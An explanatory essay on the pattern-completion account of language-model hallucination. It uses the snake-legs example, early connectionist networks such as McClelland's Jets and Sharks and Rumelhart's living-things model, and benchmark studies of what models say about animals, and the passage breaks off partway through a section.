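# Why language models state false facts by analogy: the snake-legs example and the pattern-completion account of hallucination

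## The snake-legs example and the claim it illustrates

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots like ChatGPT run on one. Language models sometimes present a plausible but false statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes two American lawyers who filed a brief in early 2023 that cited nonexistent precedents generated by ChatGPT. A federal judge fined them both.

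Language models are trained on enormous amounts of mostly accurate text, yet they still produce false statements. A common explanation, called here the pattern-completion account, is that these hallucinations arise because a model completes a statement about one thing from statements about similar things. Suppose the training text includes statements that dogs, cats and lizards have legs, but little or nothing about the legs of snakes. When somebody asks about snakes, the model follows the pattern for similar animals and outputs the false statement that snakes have legs. The example, which has no known author, is useful for teaching because it is small enough to work through by hand.

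### Next-word prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Serrano and colleagues explain that the builders usually start with a vocabulary of single characters, then repeatedly add the pair of neighbouring items that occurs most often in the training text, until the vocabulary is as large as they want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The snake example doesn't depend on how words are split, so each word below counts as one token.

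Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In practice, none of these probabilities is exactly 0. A separate step then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation with the longer text. So if a model gives "legs" a probability of 0.09 after "Snakes have", and the program draws at random, it will pick "legs" about once in eleven tries.

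The probabilities depend on parameters, adjustable numbers of which large models have billions. To set them, developers run the model over a huge body of text and nudge the parameters, again and again, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as the average over training texts of

−Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

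where *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*. Suppose the text continues "Snakes eat" with "mice". If the model had given "mice" a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it had given one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The notes also define a set of erroneous texts, in order to measure how often a model hallucinates. That set appears nowhere in the loss. At this stage nobody labels a sentence true or false, and a falsehood that people repeat often is, for the purposes of training, simply probable text. Developers then usually put the model through post-training, a later stage that turns the raw text predictor (the base model) into an assistant, and there they can reward correct answers directly.

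Facts still get into the model's parameters because good prediction requires them. For example, a model best continues "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year" when it ranks "1776" first. According to Serrano and colleagues, the closest a model comes to encoding a fact is encoding which kinds of words tend to follow a partly written sentence. Sometimes the partial sentence is enough for the model to produce the fact. When it isn't, the model still computes probabilities and some token still ranks highest, so the reader gets a fluent but false continuation.

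### A toy corpus

Suppose a model's entire training text consists of short sentences. Nine have the form "Dogs have legs", one each for dogs, cats, horses, cows, goats, frogs, lizards, turtles and crocodiles. Two more are "Cars have wheels" and "Carts have wheels". Others classify lizards, turtles, crocodiles and snakes as reptiles, and cars, carts and bicycles as vehicles. The text also states that cats and snakes eat mice. No sentence mentions a snake's legs or a bicycle's wheels. How will the model continue "Snakes have"?

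That depends on the kind of model. An n-gram model, the older kind, is a table that lists which words followed each run of *n* − 1 words in the training text, and how often. With *n* = 3, the entry for "snakes eat" contains "mice" once. There is no entry for "snakes have", because those words never appear side by side in the training text, so the estimated probability of "legs" is zero divided by zero. A bigger corpus only partly helps. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, calculate that a full table of ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words could need about 10⁵⁰ parameters. Almost any long sequence that people use will be missing from the training text.

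Engineers' standard remedy was to fall back on a shorter context. When "snakes have" is missing from the table, the model uses the counts for "have" instead. In the toy corpus, "have" comes before "legs" nine times and before "wheels" twice, so "legs" now gets a probability of 9/11, or 0.82. This resembles the snake error, but the calculation doesn't use the word "snakes", so "legs" also gets a probability of 0.82 after "bicycles have".

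Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network. Each word gets a vector, a list of numbers (30, 60 or 100 of them in their experiments, for a vocabulary of around 17,000 words), and the network computes the next word's probability from the vectors of the words before it. Laid end to end, those vectors form *x*. The network gives every candidate word a score,

*y* = *b* + *Wx* + *U* tanh(*d* + *Hx*)

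and turns the scores into probabilities by taking *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum over all candidates. The letters *b*, *d*, *W*, *U* and *H* stand for parameters, and training sets them at the same time as the word vectors. What matters for snakes is that the function is smooth. A small change in *x* makes only a small change in the probabilities, so words with nearby vectors get nearly the same continuations.

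The network learns that snakes resemble lizards from the words that follow each. Both "snakes are" and "lizards are" have to make "reptiles" probable, and because the network uses one shared set of parameters, training moves the vectors for "snakes" and "lizards" closer together. "Snakes" and "cats" also move closer because both come before "eat mice". *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) works through a parallel case with number words. "Three" and "four" both come before "teams", so the network places them close to each other. If the training data also contains "four groups", the network will give "three groups" a reasonable probability even if that phrase never appears in the data. Similarly, the network represents "snakes have" much like "lizards have", so it gives "legs" the highest probability as the next word. The same process leads it to predict "wheels"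 after "bicycles have", because bicycles appear in similar sentences to cars and carts.

The 2003 paper presents this behaviour as an advantage. A model that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room". *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses a similar corpus, in which people go to a shelter to adopt a dog, a puppy or a kitten but never a cat. A model based on counts gives "cat" zero probability there, although the word clearly fits. These are the closest examples in the literature to the snake example, and differ only in that the guess about pets is a good one. A network trained on the toy corpus cannot distinguish that guess from the bad one about snakes.

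### How many denials it takes

Real text does contain sentences denying that snakes have legs. A standard way of combining a general rate with particular evidence gives a rough idea of how many it would take to correct the model:

estimated probability of legs = (*a* × *p*) / (*a* + *n*)

Here *p* is the category rate, the share of animals that have legs. The category weight *a* is how many sentences of evidence the category counts as, and *n* is the number of denials, sentences in which snakes have no legs. The formula assumes that no sentence gives snakes legs; each one that did would add 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. If *p* is 0.9, since some animals, such as fish and worms, have no legs, and *a* is 4, then the estimate with no denials is 3.6/4, or 0.90, the same as the category rate. One denial lowers it to 0.72, four lower it to 0.45, and 36 lower it to 3.6/40, or 0.09.

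The category default is the answer that would be most likely if we knew only a thing's category. For snakes the default is "legs", and with these numbers it stays ahead until the fourth denial. If the category has more weight, the default stays ahead for longer. With *a* = 40, the estimate is still 0.82 after four denials and falls to 0.47 after 36.

The formula idealises what a network does. No network counts denials or looks up the rate for a category. It adjusts its parameters in small steps, and a sentence denying that snakes have legs also puts the words "snakes" and "legs" close together, which may have its own effects. A network also has no fixed list of categories, so somebody has to choose one before the formula gives an answer, and the answer depends on that choice. Snakes are animals and reptiles, but they are also long thin creatures like eels and earthworms, almost none of which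 have legs.

People often write that snakes have no legs, in children's books as well as in zoology, so *n* is large and current models should get this right, though there appears to be no published test of exactly this question on the leading models of 2026. The account predicts errors on exceptions that few people write about, such as caecilians, which are amphibians without legs, and some Australian skinks, which have lost their front legs but kept the back ones. People write much less about either than about frogs and lizards, and they seldom mention that an animal lacks something unless the lack is as striking as a snake's.

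### Four claims in one example

People who explain hallucination with the snake example usually assert four things at once:

1. Models generalise by similarity.
2. Where a fact is missing, the model supplies the category default.
3. The model does not mark such an answer as inferred.
4. Most hallucinations come about in this way.

One can accept the claim about similarity and doubt all the rest. Few would dispute that models generalise, since a model that did not would be no better than the table, but it is harder to say how they generalise. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that infinitely many ways of extrapolating fit the same training examples, and that any pattern in text can influence a model's predictions too little or too much. The extremes range from treating every example as a separate case to always producing the most frequent token. The snake error lies towards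 the second extreme, but since many extrapolations fit the same examples, one cannot tell from the training text alone which pattern a model will follow.

The claim about category defaults is more specific, and experiments could refute it. A model without the relevant fact might instead decline to answer, answer almost at random, or copy from the single most similar thing rather than from the category as a whole. For caecilians, the two kinds of copying would give different answers, because most amphibians have legs but the animals that caecilians most resemble are worms and snakes, which do not. If models called caecilians legless, an experimenter would not yet know whether they had learned the fact or copied it from snakes.

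On the third claim, the United Nations University writes that a language model has no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". The University of Florida library guide *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* says that models fill gaps with nearby general knowledge and state the errors with high confidence, where a person would often hesitate. This is partly right, because a probability of 0.9 for "legs" looks the same whether it is based on a hundred sentences about this animal or none. But the university's wording is too strong, since "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and post-training can make it more probable. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the network's internal state differs between a remembered answer and an inferred one.

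The last of the four claims, that most hallucinations arise this way, is the boldest, and the example supports it least. Some false answers repeat falsehoods in the training text. Serrano and colleagues mention the claim that vaccines cause autism, which people have repeated so often that a model may encode it as a pattern. Other questions ask for facts that can't be inferred from a category. Knowing that someone is Belgian or a dentist gives no hint of their birthday. A defender of the account can reply that the model still completes a pattern, in which a date follows "was born on". But that pattern explains only why the answer is a date, not why the model gave that particular date or any date at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues instead that training would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were correct, and that the usual tests then reward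 guessing over admitting ignorance.

The account is also ambiguous between two kinds of error, which may need different fixes. The toy corpus illustrates gap-filling, in which the fact was absent from training or too rare for the model to learn, so the model used the category default. An error can also come from override, in which the model learned the fact but a more common pattern outweighed it. A developer can tell them apart by asking again in different words. If a model correctly says how many legs a snake has when asked directly, but gives a snake four feet in a story, it had learned the fact and failed to use it. More text about snakes would fix gap-filling but might not fix override. The formula above describes only gap-filling, since at *n* = 36 it predicts that the model will nearly always be right, whereas override errors can occur even when the model has learned the fact.

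Something like override is easy to produce with pictures. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers altered images of animals so that birds had three legs and mammals five, then asked five models that take images as input to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models answered mostly from prior knowledge of how many legs such animals have. The parallel is imperfect because the correct count was in the image and not in anything the models had learned. Some of the errors may also have come from difficulty seeing the legs, since the models did worst on birds, whose thin legs are harder to detect.

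### A blurry image and a fill-in-the-blanks game

In February 2023 the science fiction author Ted Chiang presented a version of this account to a general audience in *The New Yorker*, comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a picture, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. Willison (2023), a software developer, summarises the comparison by describing ChatGPT as a highly lossy compression of a vast amount of information, which fills gaps with interpolation that is always grammatical. On this view, a language model produces the claim that snakes have legs by filling a gap from surrounding information, much as the software fills in a blurred patch of a photograph from the colours around it.

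The comparison drew different kinds of objections. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post, argues that Chiang had the wrong kind of compression in mind. It treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. On this account, training removes the randomness, as a juice maker removes water from orange juice, and generating text puts randomness back in. The two analogies suggest different sources of error. In Chiang's, a wrong detail is a damaged copy of something in the original file, while in the blog post's it can be a new detail that was added with the randomness. Either analogy fits the snake-legs example, but the orange juice analogy seems to fit an invented birthday better.

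*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes another part of the essay, Chiang's claim that compression explains why a chatbot's output looks novel and general without any real capacity to understand. The paper argues that compressing text may be precisely how a model forms internal representations of what the text is about, in which case a model can do both. The explanation of hallucination is compatible with either view, because it requires only that the model loses detail and fills in the gaps.

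*Do You Remember?* (2026) turns the comparison into a general theory. It proposes that the amount of hallucination is proportional to how much the compression discarded and how much freedom the system has in reconstructing it, so hallucination should be worst for rare words and rare features. This agrees with the formula above, in which errors are more likely when *n* is small. But a theory of lost detail predicts only where errors will occur, and similarity is still needed to explain why the snake gets legs and not wheels. The paper also concludes that post-training and fact-checking treat symptoms, because the cause lies in the compression itself. This does not follow, since a system that has lost a detail can still decline to supply one.

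*Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, a May 2025 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gives an example closer to the snake one. Marcus, who has warned of such errors in neural networks since 2001, compares a model's output to Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made story. The template in this case is "*Human H* is a *nationality N* *profession P* known for *Y*". Marcus's friend, the actor Harry Shearer, had sent him a biography of Shearer generated by Google's AI Overviews. The biography was right that Shearer voiced characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it got the bass player's name wrong and called Shearer British, although he was born and raised in Los Angeles. Marcus's explanation is that many entertainers, comedians and musicians are British, so the words for them often occur near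 "British", and the name "Harry Shearer" lies in a region of the model's vector space where "British actor" is a common continuation.

This error has the same structure as the snake error, with nationality in place of legs, but it is a less clear example than it seems. The training text was not missing Shearer's nationality, which is on Wikipedia, a source Marcus says these systems have surely digested. If the model had learned the fact, a default overrode it, and Marcus's explanation does not distinguish that from filling a gap. It is also not obvious that "British" is the default for entertainers. Many are British, but more of those in English-language text are presumably American, and an actor from *The Simpsons* should be American by default. The narrower category of Spinal Tap members explains the error better. Spinal Tap is a fictional English band, so a model trained on text about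 its members would plausibly associate "British" with their names.

That may well be what happened, but one reaches this explanation by starting from the error and looking for a category that fits it. One could do the same with Marcus's favourite hallucination, in which a chatbot generated the false claim that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. The essay suggests that the source was perhaps another Gary, who illustrated a book with Henrietta in its title. That would be a mix-up between two people and would involve no category default. If any resemblance counts, the account can be made to fit every error, so it predicts none. A test of the account has to specify the category and the wrong answer it leads to before the model is asked the question.

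## Neural networks that filled in missing facts, 1981 to 2004

Decades before chatbots, psychologists built neural networks that filled in missing facts from similar cases. They counted this as a success because people constantly do the same, and a theory of memory has to explain how. For example, someone who hears of an unfamiliar bird assumes that it has feathers. These networks also help in judging the pattern-completion account, because they were small enough that their builders knew every fact in them. One can see which answers a network had stored, which it had inferred, and what it had inferred them from.

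### The Jets and the Sharks

McClelland (1981), in *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics*, proposed that a memory containing only individuals could produce, on demand, the same generalisations that many psychologists of the time assumed people drew from stored summaries, such as a mental prototype of a bird.

The individuals are 27 invented members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each has a name, a gang, an age range, a level of education, a marital status and an occupation (pusher, burglar or bookie). The network has one node for each person and one for each property, but none for the typical Jet. Two-way excitatory links connect each person's node to the nodes for that person's properties. Nodes for mutually exclusive properties, such as the three occupations, inhibit each other, as do the nodes for different people.

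To query the network, the experimenter switches on one or more property nodes and leaves them on. At every step each node receives

input = *P* + *E* × (total activation of the active nodes that excite it) − *I* × (total activation of the active nodes that inhibit it)

where *P* is 0.2 for the nodes in the query and 0 for the rest, and *E* and *I* are constants (*I* is 0.03). Positive input pushes a node's activation towards a ceiling of 1 and negative input pushes it towards a floor of −0.2, while a steady decay pulls it back to a resting level below zero. After a few hundred steps the values settle, and the property nodes that are still active are the network's answer.

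When McClelland queried the network with "Jets", the nodes for being in one's twenties, having a junior high school education and being single each settled at an activation of 0.663. Each property is true of nine of the fifteen Jets, but no Jet has all three, so the network had put together a typical Jet who did not exist.

McClelland then deleted the link between "burglar" and Lance, a member of the Jets, and queried the network with the name "Lance". The name activated Lance's own node, which activated the nodes for the properties still linked to him: Jet, twenties, junior high and married. Those activated the nodes for other people with the same properties, especially John, Jim and George. All three are burglars, so their nodes activated "burglar", which settled at 0.641. Psychologists often call this default assignment. The answer was correct, since Lance had been a burglar before the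 deletion. But if the deleted link had led to "bookie", the remaining network would have been the same, and it would still have activated "burglar".

In the same query, "burglar", which the network had inferred, ended up more active than "married", which it had stored and which reached only 0.552. Anyone going by the activations would have trusted the guess more than the fact. "Divorced" also rose to 0.347 because Jim and George are divorced, even though the link between Lance and "married" was intact. The network inferred Lance's occupation from a few close neighbours, a group that nobody had defined as a category. His being a Jet didn't favour any occupation, because the Jets are evenly divided among the three.

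McClelland acknowledged that such blending can be good or bad, since it sometimes matters "what we really know about something". Raising the inhibition between the nodes for people from 0.03 to 0.05 stopped the blending. Lance's node then suppressed its neighbours, and the network left the occupation blank. A form of abstention was therefore available in 1981, but it removed good guesses as well as bad ones.

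### Rumelhart's network of living things

McClelland wired the gang network by hand. David Rumelhart's 1990 network instead learned facts about eight living things: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Timothy Rogers and McClelland built on Rumelhart's network in their 2004 book, then condensed the book into an article, *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008).

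The network receives a thing and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and has to switch on every correct completion (grow, move, fly, sing) and leave all the others off. Two layers of units lie between the input and the output, and the pattern of activity across the first is the network's representation of the thing. The connections start with small random strengths. After each example, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. The input contains no information about similarity, because "robin" and "canary" are separate units, no closer to each other than either is to "rose". The network has to learn any resemblance between them from the facts, as it did for snakes and lizards in the toy corpus.

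Rogers and McClelland stopped the training at intervals to compare the representations. After 50 epochs, or passes through the training material, all eight representations looked much the same. By epoch 100 the plants had separated from the animals, and by epoch 150 the trees had separated from the flowers. Infants follow a similar order, distinguishing animals from furniture at around seven to nine months and fish from birds somewhat later. Since 2024 researchers have looked for a comparable order in language models.

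The network learns the broad distinctions first because it initially represents all the animals in nearly the same way, so it also applies what it learns about the canary to the salmon. Training on either animal reinforces "can move", which is true of both, but training on the salmon undoes what the network learned about "can sing", which is true only of the canary.

In these networks, the strength of a property depends on which other properties it occurs with, as well as on how common it is. In another simulation, Rogers and McClelland used sixteen made-up items and gave every property to exactly four of them. Half the properties always occurred in the same clusters, while the rest were scattered. The network learned the clustered properties much sooner, although all of them appeared equally often. The pattern-completion account tends to describe a strong pattern as a common one, which leaves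 out this effect. Having legs occurs with having eyes, having skin and moving about, which should make it a stronger default than an equally common property that occurs with no others in particular.

### A pine tree with leaves

The clearest early example of an error like the snake one comes from a larger version of the network, trained on 21 plants and animals. Most of the plants have leaves, but the pine doesn't, because needles don't count as leaves in the training material. By epoch 1500 the network had received 150 lessons in which the correct response to "pine has" was to switch "leaves" off, but it still activated "leaves" strongly. It had also received as many lessons that the canary can sing, and showed no tendency to activate "sing".

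Rogers and McClelland tracked both responses over 5,000 epochs. Activation for the pine's leaves starts low, rises as the network learns what plants are like, and falls once the network has separated the pine from its relatives. The network therefore makes an error partway through training that it did not make at the start.

The formula used earlier for snakes would not have predicted such a persistent error. With a category rate of 0.9 and a category weight of 4, 150 denials bring the estimate down to 0.02. The category would need a weight of nearly 190 sentences to keep the estimate above one half. The formula treats this weight as fixed. In the network, however, every lesson about a leafy plant changes connections that the pine also uses, which partly reverses the last lesson about the pine.

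Children make errors that look similar. Some children who were shown a photograph of an echidna, a furry animal, said that it could move "because it has feet", though they agreed that they could see none. Several psychologists took such answers as evidence that children hold an implicit theory of how animals move. Rogers and McClelland suggest instead that the children had learned that things with fur and eyes usually have feet. Their simulation shows that ordinary learning is enough to produce this kind of error, but not that it causes the error in children.

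The pine error is closer to gap-filling than to override, because the network had been given the fact but had not yet learned it. More training corrected the error. Rogers and McClelland also added random noise to the representations of a fully trained network to imitate the loss of neurons. As the noise increased, the network's knowledge that a canary can sing weakened before its knowledge of more general facts, and it again attributed leaves to the pine.

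### Ducks with four legs

The noise was meant to imitate semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys people's knowledge of words and things while sparing many other abilities. In *A duck with four legs* (2003), Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues gave six patients the names of 64 familiar things and asked them to draw each one. On average, the patients included 53% of the features that most healthy people draw, compared with 95% for a healthy comparison group. Their drawings of household objects became simpler and more like boxes. Their drawings of animals also lost distinctive features, but sometimes gained wrong ones, such as extra legs on a duck.

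In a second study, three other patients drew each item while looking at a picture, then from memory about ten seconds after seeing it, and then from the name alone. They rarely added wrong features while the picture was in view, but did so more often in the other two conditions. The same patients could reproduce geometric shapes after the same delay about as well as healthy people, though they were at the low end for the most complex ones, so simple forgetting does not explain the errors. The added features were most often those shared by animals in general, less often those shared by a narrower category such as birds, and least often those peculiar to a few items. The networks predict this order, though three patients is a small sample.

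The four-legged duck is harder to explain, because birds have two legs and the default for the duck's own category would have been right. The four legs must have come from land animals, or from a vague idea of animals in general. But under the study's scoring rule, a feature belongs to animals in general only if most birds and most land animals have it, which rules out four legs. IDIVAL, a Spanish research institute whose own patients also drew four-legged ducks, offers another explanation, that the prototype of an animal is the dog. Similarly, when dogs appeared eight times as often as other land animals in training, Rogers and McClelland's larger network went through a stage of calling goats dogs. These explanations all rely on similarity but differ on what the duck's legs were copied from, and nobody could have predicted four legs from similarity alone.

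### "All ducks lay eggs"

Healthy adults make a related mistake with generics, which are general statements without "all" or "most", such as "ducks lay eggs". A generic stays true despite exceptions. Drakes and ducklings lay no eggs, but nobody thinks this makes the sentence false. The proportion of a group that fits a generic doesn't determine whether people accept it, either. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although more than 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

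Adding "all" to "ducks lay eggs" should lead people to reject it, since male ducks don't lay eggs. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, asked 56 adults to judge such sentences. They accepted statements of this type 51% of the time, but statements like "all cars have radios" only 13% of the time, even though the share of cars with radios is surely higher than the share of ducks that lay eggs. Their answers depended on whether the property seemed to belong to the nature of the kind.

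The participants may have taken the sentence to mean all species of duck, or all female ducks. To discourage those readings, Leslie and colleagues told another group how many members each kind has (431 million ducks, for instance) before asking. Acceptance fell to 30%, so alternative readings may explain part of the effect, or the figures may simply have made people think harder. Ignorance does not explain the rest, because in a further experiment the effect persisted among people who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs. The researchers conclude that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that people sometimes fall back on it when a sentence asks for something stricter. Since these people knew the relevant fact and still answered from the general pattern, this looks more like overriding a known fact than filling in a missing one.

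Generics also complicate the idea of a category rate. Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The Language of Generalization*, point out that "robins lay eggs" sounds true and "robins are female" does not, although each holds for about half of all robins. In their model, a generic is true if the property's prevalence *p* exceeds a threshold *θ*, but the listener doesn't know the threshold and has to weigh every possibility:

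*L*(*p*, *θ* | generic) ∝ *P*(*θ*) × *P*(*p*) if *p* > *θ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *P*(*p*) is what the listener already believes about how common the property is in different kinds of animal. Suppose that in half of all kinds no member lays eggs, and in the other half 50% do. A listener who hears "robins lay eggs" can rule out zero, and so goes from even odds between the two figures to the correct one, 50%. The listener learns nothing from "robins are female", because about half the members of nearly every kind are female. So people use generics when they are informative, and a learner who treated them as reports of how many animals have a property would get the numbers wrong. Researchers have since tested language models with generics too.

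### Marcus's objection

Marcus traces the warning to *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which argued that a network with overlapping representations will spread what it learns about one individual to others who resemble it. For example, Lance and John, from the 1981 study, are both married Jets in their twenties with a junior high school education, and both are burglars. A network that represents people by such features will give them nearly the same pattern of activity. If it learns that Lance has broken an arm, it will adjust connections that John's pattern also uses, and it will then respond as if John had broken an arm too.

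This process is what makes networks so slow to learn that the canary sings, so the two sides hardly disagreed about the mechanism. *Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) lists both Marcus's book and a 1999 paper by McClelland and Plaut among works which hold that networks need overlapping features to generalise. They disagreed about what else the mind must have. In his opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, Marcus places this disagreement within a larger controversy over whether the mind manipulates symbols, as a computer program does, or is built from units that have nothing essential to do with sentences.

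Researchers who favoured neural networks could answer that the overlap is useful. Rumelhart had added a new input unit for "sparrow" to the trained network and taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The network then activated "fly", "wings" and "feathers" for the sparrow, which nobody had taught it. For properties that varied among the birds in its training, it gave intermediate values. These are good inferences, and a system that stored each individual separately would not make them. But the same training for a penguin would have activated the same properties, including "fly", which is false of penguins.

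In 1995, before Marcus's book appeared, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly had proposed another part of the answer, which was that the brain has two learning systems. A slow system in the neocortex builds up general knowledge from overlapping representations. A fast system in the medial temporal lobes records new experiences separately and passes them to the slow one gradually, because a network trained quickly on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. People with extensive damage to the fast system struggle to learn new arbitrary facts but keep their general knowledge, as the theory predicts. On this view, the fast system would record Lance's broken arm separately, so it need not affect what is stored about John.

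That answer is consistent with much of Marcus's argument, since it protects individual facts by adding a store with less overlap. Rumelhart's network had only the slow system, as does the network trained on the toy corpus. Rumelhart's eventually got the pine right because its training data specified both the present and the absent properties of every plant and animal, which ordinary text seldom does.

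## Tests of what language models say about animals, since 2019

By 2019, language models trained on ordinary text were good enough for researchers to question them directly about animals. Most of these experiments were done before 2025 on models that are now obsolete, so the scores don't describe current models. The designs are still useful because they show how many things besides analogy can produce an error like the snake-legs example.

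### Birds with four legs

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Birds have four legs?!*, recorded an error very close to the snake one. They tested BERT, a Google language model that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Given the sentence "A bird usually has ___ legs", the larger version, BERT-Large, ranked "four" first among the number words. The sentence comes from NumerSense, a test whose 1,131 core items also cover things like the tires on a bicycle and the faces of a cube. BERT-Large ranked the right number first on 37.6% of them. The best model without extra training, RoBERTa-Large, reached 45.9%, while people who could not look anything up reached 89.7%.

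The answer "four" seems to have come largely from the word "legs", rather than from a default based on the many four-legged animals people write about. When the researchers replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words, "four" still came first, with an average probability of 39.3% against 18.3% for "two". "Four" also came first when they asked about the wheels of random things. The n-gram model in the toy example made a similar error when it fell back on a shorter context and gave legs to bicycles. An average over random words can't show how much "bird" contributed in the original sentence, but it does show that an error can look like an analogy without being one.

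Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, found errors that are even harder to explain by category. They compared the probabilities of "legs", "fins" and "wings" after phrases such as "A wolf has", for 19 animals. BERT ranked "wings" first for all 19, though no sensible category makes wings the default for a wolf. Every answer was wrong, since the test excluded birds and flying insects because they have both wings and legs. With the plural, as in "Wolves have", BERT was right 42.1% of the time. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word, was right 47.3% of the time with the singular and 36.8% with the plural.

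Lake and Murphy also tested whether the models would classify 31 animals as birds, insects, mammals or fish. They had dropped two reptiles because BERT's vocabulary has no single token for "reptile". BERT classified 54.8% of the animals correctly in the singular and 77.4% in the plural, and its singular and plural answers differed for about half of the animals. It classified squirrels as mammals but a squirrel as a bird. GPT-2 was more accurate, but its answers still differed for 35.5% of the animals.

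This complicates the suggestion that a developer can tell gap-filling from override by rephrasing the question. When half the answers change between singular and plural, some of the correct ones are probably luck. The probabilities were also tiny. After "Dolphins are", BERT gave "mammals" a probability of 0.0024, higher than for "fish" or "birds", but it would almost never have produced any of the three.

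### One property, two animals

A researcher can cancel out habits of phrasing by keeping the phrase fixed and changing only the animal. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) does this with 49,280 pairs of sentences, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is right about a pair if

log *p*(can fly | A robin) > log *p*(can fly | A penguin)

If a model tends to produce "can fly" after any noun at all, that raises both sides equally.

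The 22 models in the study were good at telling which of two things has a property when the two had little in common, such as a bear and a bottle for the property of breathing. When the two were similar, accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points. The best score on any set of similar pairs was 76%, by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, while the worst model scored 71% on random pairs. So these models confused properties mostly between similar things, as the pattern-completion account predicts. This supports the claim that models generalise by similarity, but it doesn't show that they fall back on a category.

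Misra and colleagues used invented animals to test whether models apply a known animal's properties to a new one. If a wug is a robin, for example, it should have a robin's properties. They then added a second invented animal as a distraction. The table gives the 22 models' average accuracy on animal properties, with an example of each kind of pair. Guessing would score 50%.

| Sentence that should be more probable | Sentence that should be less probable | Accuracy |
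|---|---|---|
| A sparrow can fly. | An ostrich can fly. | 67.1% |
| A wug is a sparrow. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is an ostrich. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| A dax is an ostrich. A wug is a sparrow. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 59.2% |
| A wug is a sparrow. A dax is an ostrich. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 47.2% |

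The last row suggests that the models were doing something cruder than the inheritance the second row seems to show. When the distraction came just before the conclusion, the models that predict the next word tended to give the property to whichever invented animal the text had mentioned last. Larger models of this type did worse. GPT-J fell 26 points below chance, even on facts it had got right about the real animals, and on a smaller set of sentences GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was below chance too. Choosing the last animal mentioned gives the right answer in the third row, so that score may overstate the models' ability. Nobody had tested people on these sentences, though probably few would conclude that the dax can fly.

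### Teaching a model that robins can dax

In those tests the new information was in the prompt. Gap-filling happens earlier, in training, when what a model learns about dogs and lizards changes what it later produces about snakes. The same three researchers came closer to testing this in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (2022). Psychologists use the term "property induction" for extending a new property from some things to others, as when someone hears that robins have a certain bone and assumes that sparrows do too.

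They began by training BERT and two similar models to label statements such as "a cat has fur" true or false. Next they taught each model that one to five animals of some category had an invented property, for instance that a robin can dax, and continued until it labelled all of those statements correctly. Then they measured how far the property had spread to a set of *n* other animals:

*G* = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(True | "*c*ᵢ can dax")

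where *c*ᵢ is the *i*th animal in the set. A score closer to zero means that the property spread more. Afterwards they restored the model's old parameters and started again with another property or other animals, for 2,400 trials per model.

In all three models, the property spread more to other members of the category than to outsiders, even the outsiders whose word vectors were closest to those of the animals in the lesson. Marcus had warned about this process, which is useful when the lesson is about a kind of bone but harmful when it is about a broken wing.

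The researchers then looked at animals whose properties overlap more with another category than with their own: the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. When a model was taught that dolphins can dax, it extended the property more to mammals than to fish, even though dolphins have much in common with fish. The same preference for the animal's own category held on average for the other five. If models favor an animal's category over its resemblance to other animals, a model with no information about caecilians, which are legless amphibians that look like worms, should say that they have legs.

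There are two reasons for caution. The true and false statements used in the first stage of training included category memberships, such as that a dog is a canine, so that stage may have strengthened the preference. Also, many texts describe dolphins as mammals but far fewer describe caecilians as amphibians, so a model may have learned little about which category to draw on for caecilians.

### Membership and resemblance

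Psychologists had disagreed about the same question in people. According to one theory, people store categories in a hierarchy and apply each category's properties to everything below it, so they infer that whatever is true of birds is true of every bird. But in Steven Sloman's 1998 experiments, people were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that they might simply be judging similarity.

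Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, put the question to four models that had been through post-training: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. A typical prompt was "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

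*P*(Yes) = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

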